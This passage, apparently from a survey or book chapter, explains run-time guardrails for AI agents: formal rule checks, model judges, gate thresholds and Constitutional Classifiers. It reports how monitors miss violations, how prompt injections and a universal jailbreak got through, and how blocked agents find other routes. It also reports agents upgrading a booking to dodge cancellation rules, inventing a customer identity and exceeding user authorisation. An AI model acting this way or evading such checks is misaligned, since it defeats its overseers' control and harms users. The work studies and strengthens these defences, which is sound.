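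Cao and Bansal compare predictions with results, which has the advantage that a new page causes no alarm if the agent's world model predicts it correctly. A guardrail could compare each tool's reply with the prediction and, after a mismatch, require approval for the next irreversible call. Requiring approval then is too late if the call that produced the mismatch already did the harm.

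## Written rules translated into formal constraints

Companies that deploy agents usually already have written rules on refunds, access or confidential files. SafePred passes such rules to a language model, which interprets them again at every step. Several teams instead translate each rule once into a formula that ordinary software can evaluate before every call. The software gives the same answer each time, and a theorem prover can sometimes show that a whole plan satisfies the formula. The avoid set consists of every sequence of calls that makes a formula false, so a mistranslated rule misspecifies the avoid set.

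### From a sentence to a run-time check

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, formalise a rule for an airline's agent that amounts to "never cancel a booking without first looking it up". They work with the *trace*, the list of the agent's tool calls so far with their arguments and results. For every call $c$ that cancels a booking, the trace must contain an earlier call $c'$ that looks up the same booking:

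$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}.\ \ \exists c' \in \text{Lookup}.\ \ c' \prec c \ \wedge\ \text{id}(c') = \text{id}(c)$$

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there exists", and $\prec$ means "happened before".

A monitor enforces the formula while the agent works. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace and scans the entries to check whether the formula still holds. Suppose the agent has looked up booking 123 and now proposes to cancel booking 456. The extended trace contains a cancellation with no matching lookup, so the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing lookup to the agent. The agent then looks up booking 456 and retries the cancellation, which passes. The check needs no theorem prover and takes almost no time compared with running the language model.

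This works for prohibitions because a forbidden call breaks the rule at once. The monitor can check a duty such as "after writing a file, read it back" only when the task ends, because until then the agent may still read the file.

Translating even the booking rule required some choices, because the English sentence doesn't specify whether the lookup has to succeed or how recent it must be. The formula accepts a lookup that returned an error. It also accepts one from 40 calls ago, even if somebody has changed the booking since.

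### Words that need definitions

The rule "do not share sensitive data with outsiders" has an even simpler logical form:

$$\forall c \in \text{Share}.\ \ \text{sensitive}(\text{content}(c)) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{outsider}(\text{recipient}(c))$$

In the booking rule, every symbol stood for something the airline's software records, such as a tool or a booking number. A mail system has no record of what is sensitive or who is an outsider, so the translator has to invent definitions. Each plausible definition gets some cases wrong:

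| Word in the rule | A definition software can check | Harmful case it allows | Proper case it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | A call to `send_email` | A public link to the file | Returning a form to the outsider who wrote it |
| Sensitive | The file has a "confidential" label | Salaries in an unlabelled spreadsheet | A published report with an old label |
| Data | Text copied from such a file | A summary of the salaries in new words | The clinic's address, copied from such a file |
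| Outsiders | Addresses outside the company's domain | A former employee whose account still works | A patient who asks for her own results |

The summary is especially hard to catch. He and colleagues' formulas can require a value to come from an earlier result, such as a refund amount from the booking record. But when a language model writes an email, everything it has read may have influenced the text. If the monitor treats every later message as derived from the payroll file, it blocks ordinary email for the rest of the task, and if it looks only for copied text, it misses the summary. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which studies how to monitor whole traces, says that rules that depend on history require reliable records of where data came from.

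The example email rules published by He et al. avoid these difficulties. One requires a non-empty subject line, and another requires each recipient's address to contain "@". When the team checked that its formulas covered a policy, it required a formula only for rules "enforceable over the tool-call trace", so a rule that can't be checked from the trace gets no formula.

### AgentSpec, VeriGuard and ShieldAgent

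*AgentSpec* (2025) offers a small language in which users and organisations can write their own rules. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement step. For example, a rule could be triggered when the agent is about to make a payment, check whether the amount exceeds a threshold, and if so ask the user to confirm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents, and took milliseconds per rule. The software applies each rule exactly as written, but there is no proof that the rules are the right ones.

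*VeriGuard* (2025) adds a proof. According to Dantas and colleagues, it generates a policy as program code, verifies the code against a formal contract before deployment, and then uses the code as the run-time monitor. The proof shows only that the code matches the contract. If the contract defines an outsider as anyone whose address is outside the clinic's domain, code that applies this definition perfectly will pass verification and still let the agent send records to a former employee whose account works. If one language model writes both the contract and the code, it can make the same mistake in both.

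ShieldAgent, another guardrail from 2025, combines rules with probabilistic logic. In such a logic, rules have weights and the result is a probability. For example, an unknown recipient might multiply the odds of a violation by nine, and a request from the file's owner might divide them by three. Starting from even odds, the two together give odds of three to one, or a 75% chance of a violation. Weights suit uncertain facts, such as whether an unlabelled file is sensitive. But if the weights are wrong, even a correct calculation gives a wrong probability.

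### Soteria's verified plans

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, uses both a proof and a monitor. A language model drafts formulas from policy documents and tool descriptions, and people check the drafts clause by clause. Some formulas are tool contracts, which set conditions on a single call. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee that the call returns a confirmation number. Others, like the booking rule, cover the whole trace. The team produced 24 formulas for airline customer service, 33 for a shop and 41 for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks such as managing files and editing documents. Each set took a few hours.

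For each task, a language model first writes a plan as a flowchart. The program verifier Dafny then checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the trace formulas. In one example, the plan looks up a booking, works out its age and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it before any tool runs. The model can revise a plan up to eight times.

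The proof covers every run that follows the plan, provided the tools behave as their contracts specify and any step left to a language model meets its stated condition. Plans can't contain loops. Because the agent may depart from the plan, a monitor also checks each call as it happens. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan provides a permitted way to continue.

The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking any formula. The rivals were AgentSpec and two other guardrails.

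| Model and tasks | No guardrail | Best rival | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues also report that agents using Soteria never violated a formula. A correctly built monitor should achieve this, because the test counted violations using the same formulas the monitor enforced.

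The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but the proof seems to explain only a small part of them. GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% of the airline tasks with an unverified plan and 46% with a verified one. Adding reusable sub-plans raised this to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same steps gave 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. The size of Soteria's advantage is also uncertain. In five repeat runs of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, limited to three plan revisions, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

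Enforcing the rules also reduced task completion on Toolathlon. Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guardrail, including those in which it broke a rule, and 18.6% with Soteria.

### How a provable formula can state the wrong rule

Write $\varphi$ for the rule people intended and $\hat\varphi$ for its translation. A proof shows that every run of the plan satisfies $\hat\varphi$. The runs are sure to satisfy $\varphi$ as well only if

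$$\hat\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$$

which means that every trace that breaks the intended rule also breaks the translated one. This is the earlier condition that the estimated avoid set contain the true one. Dafny can't check it, because $\varphi$ exists only as an English sentence and in the minds of the people who wrote it.

If the translator of the booking rule forgets the condition $\text{id}(c') = \text{id}(c)$, the result is still a well-formed formula, and a prover can verify plans against it. But an agent that looks up booking 123 and then cancels booking 456 would satisfy it.

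A formula can also be true because it never applies. If the rule about outsiders refers to a tool called `share_file`, but the agent shares files by calling `send_email`, the trace never contains a call to `share_file`, so the formula holds for every trace and every plan passes. The owner sees no violations or blocked calls and may conclude that the agent is well behaved.

These two mistakes are easy to fix once noticed, but one of He and colleagues' recorded runs shows a harder problem. The airline lets customers cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or they have insurance. An agent with no guardrail upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet their two cancellation formulas would allow the cancellation if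 the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade and confirmed that the customer hadn't flown. The benchmark's scoring program gave the run full credit. The formulas match the written conditions closely, but it is still unclear what the airline meant to allow.

### How often translations are wrong

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct. In *Planetarium*, the source of this figure, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave language models English descriptions of puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. The models had to write each puzzle in PDDL, a language for giving a planning program the objects, starting facts and goal. An algorithm then compared each result with the correct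 version and accepted any equivalent one.

GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a solvable puzzle in 94.4%, but the correct puzzle in only 24.8%. In about 70% of cases, a planner could have returned a working plan for the wrong problem. The best model with extra training, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. The survey's range comes from these two results, both on a single benchmark with models from 2024.

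These figures may overstate how often a model would mistranslate a safety rule. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the puzzle's definition didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these extra types. The puzzles were also long, most commonly with 41 to 60 facts, and one wrong fact made the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each fact right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a 45-fact puzzle entirely right only about 25% of the time.

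A single safety rule has fewer parts than that, but a policy has many rules. If each of the 24 airline formulas independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 48%. The puzzles also used exact statements, such as "block 1 is on block 2", while a word like "sensitive" has no single correct translation to check against.

Evidence on other formal languages is also thin. Dantas and colleagues found that models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. However, no study in their review showed models getting the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks.

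### The verifier tax

Even a correct rule may not lead to a safe result, because the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, using 2,970 episodes and two fairly small models. In some episodes, a verifier checked each proposed action and sent rejected ones back for revision. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, so the study tested a model's judgement rather than compiled formulas.

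An audit script then checked for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without confirmation, and using an invented identifier. The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier received the written rules. "Safely" means without any violation.

| Model and tasks | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | Verifier: completed | Verifier: completed safely |
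|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the study, the verifier blocked at most 94% of unsafe actions, a rate reached with GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. Agents using the verifier completed under 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The verifier didn't cause this low rate, which was as low or lower without it, but it clearly increased token use, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

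The 94% also can't cover everything the audit counted as a violation. In the study's breakdown, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes contained an invented identifier. If the verifier had stopped 94% of all violations, including these, the number that got through would imply more than 4,000 rejections on the shop tasks alone, but the whole study recorded only about 2,500. The verifier probably failed to recognise most invented identifiers, which Sah and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for verifiers that only read text. If so, the 94% describes only the violations it could recognise.

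Dantas and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that agents invent identifiers to get around a block. But the agent in the study's main example had no verifier, so blocking can't have caused it to invent an identity. A customer was reluctant to give personal details, and the agent logged in as "John Doe" with postcode 12345, which the simulated shop accepted. Among episodes with a verifier, 18.7% succeeded when the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% when neither happened.

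A formula could catch many of these violations. Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a gate that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. The gate is much like the rule that a refund amount must come from the booking record.

Other results suggest that how much blocking reduces task completion depends on what the agent can do after a block. With Soteria, Opus completed about 90% of the tasks without a violation on a later version of the same benchmark, although the models and rules differed. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers the model to a permitted call while it is still writing the forbidden one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

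The survey rates the evidence for both the translation figure and the verifier tax as Very Low, the lowest level on the GRADE scale for certainty of evidence. This rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven of the survey's nine main claims received it. These two did because each rests on a single study, in a narrow domain, with weaknesses in its methods. A repeat of the survey's search found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed, including the one on ShieldAgent.

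### Human review, back-translation and narrow domains

Supporters of formal rules can reply that people can check a translation before relying on it. Each of He and colleagues' sets of formulas took a few hours of review to produce, and a company can reuse a set for every task of the same kind. Reviewing 24 formulas is far easier than reviewing every email an agent sends. But while auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones that the first review hadn't caught.

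Another safeguard is back-translation, in which a program turns each formula back into English for the rule's owner to read. The rule about outsiders might come back as "Never email a file labelled confidential to an address outside the clinic's domain." An owner who knows that most of the clinic's spreadsheets have no label would see that the formula misses them. However, a language model might reproduce the original sentence and hide the invented definitions, so fixed sentence templates would be safer. The owner would also have to notice what the formula omits, such as public links.

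Showing the owner example traces could help with this. Few people would think of the business-class upgrade when reading the cancellation rule, but anyone at the airline who saw it in a trace could decide whether to allow it.

Formal rules work well in narrow domains. The airline's cancellation policy refers to booking times, ticket classes and insurance, and the airline's database records all of them, which is a good reason to use formulas there. Formulas can't handle words like "sensitive" unless the company first replaces them with something its software records.

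A clinic could allow its agent to send test results only to addresses that the patient has approved in her record. This rule would block a proper message to a new specialist until the patient approved the address. Like any check on recorded consent, it would work only if the record was up to date.

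## Written rules applied by a fallible model judge

A clinic might not want to block every message to an unapproved address, because many of them, such as a reply about opening hours, contain nothing about a patient. To let those through, the clinic needs something that reads each message and decides whether it contains personal data. It can use a *judge*, a fallible model that decides whether a proposed action violates a rule.

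Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what a run-time gate can guarantee with and without a judge. The running example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a daily cap.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

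Ordinary software can check the cap exactly from a running total for each recipient, and it can check the revocation from one stored yes-or-no value. It can also check the approved list, but a judge has to decide whether something "contains personal data".

### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

Ray first assumes that every fact the gate uses is correct. The gate has to decide before each call, because nobody can take back an email or a transfer. It should block every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and never interfere with a run that follows the rule throughout.

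For a gate to do both, the first theorem requires that every violation of the rule show in a finite history of calls and that the gate be able to recognise which histories are still good. The gate then blocks any call that would turn a good history into a bad one. The daily cap qualifies, because the call that exceeds it completes the violation.

The rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" does not qualify because it is not clearly broken at any particular moment, and the same is true of the duty to read a file back after writing it. A gate that allows the payment can't undo the violation if no confirmation follows, and a gate that blocks it may stop a payment that someone would have confirmed. The company could instead require confirmation before the payment, which a gate can enforce.

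Owners would also like a program that warns them when a rule can never block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule if the rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up. Such a program is possible for spending caps, revocations and similar rules.

### Misses and false blocks

In Ray's experiments, a judge rates from 0 to 100 how likely an action is to violate a policy, and the gate blocks the action if the rating reaches a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the *false-block rate*, the share of compliant actions that the gate blocks.

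Suppose a judge gives only three ratings. Among violating emails, 70% get a high rating, 25% a medium one and 5% a low one. Among compliant emails, the shares are 2%, 18% and 80%.

| Ratings the gate blocks | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| High | 30% | 2% |
| High and medium | 5% | 20% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Joining these points gives the trade-off curve. A gate can reach a point between two rows by blocking some actions at random. For example, blocking a random half of the actions rated medium gives a miss rate of 17.5% and a false-block rate of 11%.

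Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result, to show that no gate with the same information can do better than this curve. The best gate starts with the rating most over-represented among violations. A high rating is 35 times as common among violations as among compliant emails, a medium one about 1.4 times, and a low one 0.06 times. A gate needs better information, such as access to the consent records, to get below the curve.

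Extra information can't make the best possible gate worse, but a real judge may use it badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic also gave the judge the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs, it did worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorised. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest violations, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

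This judge replaces prompts that ask the user to approve each action. Users accept 93% of those prompts. It has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as disabling logs or sending internal data outside. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured how often the judge blocked harmless calls, and how often it missed synthetic attempts to leak data and "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user authorised.

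| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepts more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, and recommends the system to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. It has since made this mode the default on several subscription plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The 17% figure comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed.

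### Small error rates over many decisions

An error rate that looks low for one decision can be high for a whole task. If errors are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of at least one in $n$ decisions is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a 2% miss rate and 50 violating proposals, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

With a 1% false-block rate and 200 compliant actions, the chance of at least one false block is $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$.

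Fifty violating proposals would be a lot for an ordinary agent. If each of 50 proposals has only a 2% chance of being a violation, and the judge misses 2% of violations, the chance of any miss falls to about 2%. The chance also depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. An agent may propose the same kind of violation 50 times to a judge that either always recognises it or never does. The chance of any miss could then be as low as 2%, but a miss would let all 50 violations through. The average number of misses across 50 violations is one whether or not the errors are independent.

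An owner can reduce both kinds of error by using the judge less often. If 180 of the assistant's 200 compliant emails go to approved recipients, software can allow those without the judge, and the chance that the judge wrongly blocks at least one of the other 20 is about 18%. Claude Code similarly lets the agent read files and edit files in its own project without the judge's approval.

### A certificate for a fallible judge

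An owner can choose the threshold by trial and error or calibrate it to get a guarantee. Ray uses conformal prediction, as AnySafe does to set its threshold for matching images. The owner has the judge score examples of violating actions, then picks a threshold that few of the scores fall below.

For a task of $H$ steps, the owner divides the allowed risk $\delta$ by $H$. With $n$ violating examples, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

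$$k = \left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The chance of a miss is at most $\delta/H$ at each step, so the chance of any miss in the task is at most $\delta$, even if the misses are not independent. This is an average over possible sets of examples, so the threshold from one particular set may do worse.

If $k$ is zero, there are too few examples to support any threshold, and the gate has to block everything. Limiting risk to 5% requires at least 19 violating examples for a single step and 999 for 50 steps. Ray notes that the owner can avoid this increase by calibrating on whole tasks, so that 19 recorded tasks are enough for a certificate, though not necessarily for a useful threshold. A gate that blocks everything also satisfies the certificate, just as the shield that permitted only HALT had a certified risk of zero.

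The guarantee also assumes that the violations in the calibration set are exchangeable with those the agent will propose later. Real violations are rare, so an owner may be tempted to have a language model invent some. Anthropic reports a miss rate of 5.7% on synthetic data leaks, which would be a poor guide to the 17% it reports on real overeager actions, although part of the gap may arise because these are different kinds of violation. Calibration on ordinary violations also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can invalidate the guarantee by manipulating what the judge reads.

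Ray compared 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated guardrails, on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. Of these instructions, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray measured each judge's *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker's goal scores higher than a randomly chosen user request, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

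None of the other judges was detectably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model with an AUC of 0.813, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. But with so few instructions, the comparison could typically detect only AUC differences of about 0.10 or more, so it can't show that the judges are equally good.

When Ray calibrated the judges to a 5% miss rate, all 23 gates blocked everything. This reflects the sample size more than the judges' quality, because each calibration used half of the 35 violations and a 5% target requires at least 19. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the user requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of the goals, but with so few examples the true rate could be as high as 26.4%, so Ray doesn't count this as evidence that the gate met its target.

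The larger judge blocked far fewer compliant calls on a set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together by hand. With a target of 10%, this judge, which has seven billion parameters, blocked only 3% of the compliant calls, while one with half a billion parameters still blocked them all. The AgentDojo test was harder partly because the judges saw each instruction without its context. A request to transfer money can have the same wording whether it comes from the user or an attacker.

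### Can a judge recognise permission?

To test whether judges use context, Ray built 123 pairs in which the tool call and all the wording were identical. The two members of each pair differed in whether the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, or from a tool's output, which had none. A judge that looked only at the action would do no better than chance.

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gave both members of every pair the same score. A three-billion-parameter model did so in 108 pairs and ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in the other 15. A seven-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. So a judge can take permission into account, at least when its input states clearly who gave the instruction. Ray cautions that the test doesn't measure accuracy on natural records, where it may be much less clear who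 gave the instruction.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) also keeps the operation fixed and varies the authorisation, using 40 test scenarios with four contexts each. PolicyGuard, one of the guardrails tested, failed to return a valid label for 67 of the 160 inputs. A gate needs a default for such cases. Blocking them all would stop every authorised operation among them, and allowing them all would let every unauthorised one through. A neutral score still leads to one or the other, depending on the gate's threshold. Ray scored unreadable replies as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a gate blocks if its threshold is 0.5 and allows if it is 0.7.

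Permission was also the main difficulty for Anthropic's judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the judge treated the request as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

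These errors would be hard to correct by changing the threshold. A user who says "clean up" may or may not want the history overwritten, and no judge can tell which if the conversation doesn't make it clear. The agent could ask the user before force-pushing.

### When blocking changes the next proposal

The error rates so far come from fixed sets of actions. In use, an agent sees that the gate has blocked a call and proposes something else, as the clinic's assistant did when it switched from email to a public link. The verifier tax also results from what agents do after a block. Ray proves that judge scores and records of ungated runs may not be enough to predict how a gate will perform.

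The proof compares two agents that behave identically without a gate. Each makes two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. Suppose the first proposal is a violation 10% of the time, and the second is always harmless if the gate allowed the first. After a block, agent A's second proposal is still harmless, but half of agent B's are violations. To rule out harm, the gate has to block the first proposal for both agents, which stops a compliant action 90% of the time. It can then allow agent A's second proposal but has to block agent B's, so it blocks an average of 0.9 compliant actions for agent A and 1.4 for agent B. Nobody could predict this difference from ungated runs, because the agents differ only after a block.

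A gate may therefore need to keep a record of what it blocked. In another of Ray's models, an agent's first proposal scores high 40% of the time and low otherwise. It is a violation 80% of the time if it scores high and 20% if it scores low. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always scores low. This second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high, but only 2% if the first scored low.

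A gate that blocks only high scores lets a violation through in 36% of runs. Low-scoring first proposals account for 12 percentage points of this, and retries after a block account for 24. Reducing this risk to 5% requires blocking an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run with a gate that stores the first score, 0.86 with one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 with one that has a single fixed threshold.

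Ray also ran a real agent, a seven-billion-parameter model, with the gate switched on. The agent worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes in which attackers had planted instructions in the data it read. The episodes covered banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
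| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to four, partly by blocking most of the agent's calls. In the three areas where attacks had succeeded without a gate, it blocked 91%, 60% and 62% of calls. Blocking the same shares at random would have left about 14 successful attacks, if each attack needed one call and the agent didn't retry. The judge's ability to tell harmful calls from harmless ones therefore seems to account for the further drop from 14 to four. In office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

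The more lenient gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Its judge had done far better on the permission test than the smaller model behind the stricter gate, which suggests that a good score on fixed examples is not enough. But the two gates also used different thresholds, so this isn't a direct comparison of the judges. Gemma-2-9B did no better when Ray tried it at three high thresholds. At the lowest, it blocked 35% of the banking calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

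Ray reran 389 episodes to see which attacks the gates prevented and which succeeded only with a gate. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, and five others succeeded only when it was on. The more lenient gate prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some may be due to chance, because successful attacks on the ungated agent also fell from 45 to 38 between runs of the same episodes.

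Dantas and colleagues describe a similar gap between the safety of individual actions, which most systems verify, and the safety of a whole task. Owners therefore need to test a judge with blocking switched on. Anthropic limits the harm from repeated attempts by calling in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. It says an agent usually finds another way after a false block, but gives no figures for how often that way is safe.

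### From a written constitution to a trained judge

Claude Code's judge reads its rules in a prompt. A judge can also be trained on examples generated from the rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop people from obtaining help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They start with a *constitution*, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

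A language model without the usual safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The team translates and rewords the examples for variety, adds harmless questions from other sources, and uses all of this to train one classifier for users' messages and another for the guarded model's answers. The output classifier estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

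The permitted categories are meant to limit false blocks. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk might learn to block all chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier built in a similar way, has more examples of harmless requests close to a forbidden category (47.9% of its 1.26 million records) than of harmful requests (35.0%).

In an automated test, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. In a week-long public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

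The latest published results are in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system judges each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A classifier that uses very little compute reads the guarded model's internal activations during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute.

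Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The earlier rate was 0.38%, but much of the improvement may not come from the new design, since a version of the old design that the team built for comparison refused only 0.073%. The system also ran as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them, so the 0.05% figure leaves out whatever users would have written after a refusal.

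Testers spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Tests of the old design found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't firmly establish that the new system is harder to defeat.

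These tests covered conversations about weapons, so they don't show how well such a classifier would judge tool calls. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, but the text of an email with test results may not show whether the patient agreed to share them. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta built to detect harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among Ray's hand-made tool calls but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10% respectively.

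The clinic could write its own constitution that permits "sending results to a relative whom the patient has approved" and forbids "sending results to a relative without the patient's approval". A language model could produce thousands of examples of each. But it could only distinguish the two categories by stating in every example whether the patient had approved, and the clinic's real emails may leave that out.

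## Acting when several avoid sets are plausible

The clinic can write a rule about test results fairly easily, but patients disagree about what else is private. Some would mind if a relative even learned that they had an appointment. Every method so far uses one avoid set at a time, including the filters that let a user replace the set by supplying an image or a sentence. An agent can instead keep several candidate sets and consider all of them when it chooses an action.

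### Three rules for one reminder

Suppose the clinic tells its assistant not to share private information without consent. The assistant proposes to email an appointment reminder to an address that a patient shares with her family. There is a 30% chance that a relative opens the reminder, and a 2% chance that a relative opens it and it states the reason for the visit. The owner has three readings of "private" and gives each a weight equal to the estimated probability that the clinic means it.

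| What counts as private | Weight | Chance that the reminder causes a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and diagnoses | 0.6 | 0 |
| Those and the reason for a visit | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| All of those and the fact of having an appointment | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The owner accepts a risk of at most 5% for each message.

A cautious owner can tell the assistant to avoid the union of all the candidate sets. Here the strictest reading includes the other two, so it is the union. The risk is therefore 30%, and the assistant is not allowed to send the reminder. This rule works without weights and protects the patient whichever listed reading is right.

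When the candidate sets don't overlap, the union can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the risk is 2% under each of five readings, but comes from a different event in each. The chance that at least one of the five events happens can be as high as 10%, which is over the limit. But if exactly one reading is right, the true risk is 2% whichever one it is. The owner could therefore limit the highest of the individual risks, the *worst case* over the candidates. For the reminder, the union and the worst case both give 30%.

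An owner who trusts the weights can limit the average risk instead:

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.036$$

This is below 5%, so the assistant may send the reminder. But the same reading applies to every reminder, so the risks don't average out over time. If the assistant sends 100 reminders like this one, the clinic should expect zero, two or 30 breaches, depending on which reading is right.

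The weights could also represent the shares of patients who hold each view. In that case 3.6% is the actual rate of breaches, and the 10% of patients with the strictest view suffer five-sixths of them. The average doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls.

The assistant can also ask a person whenever the candidate readings differ on whether an action is within the limit. Two readings put the reminder below 5% and one puts it above, so the assistant asks the manager. If the manager says that having an appointment is private, the owner can drop the other two readings, and the assistant won't need to ask about this again.

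### A reading that nobody listed

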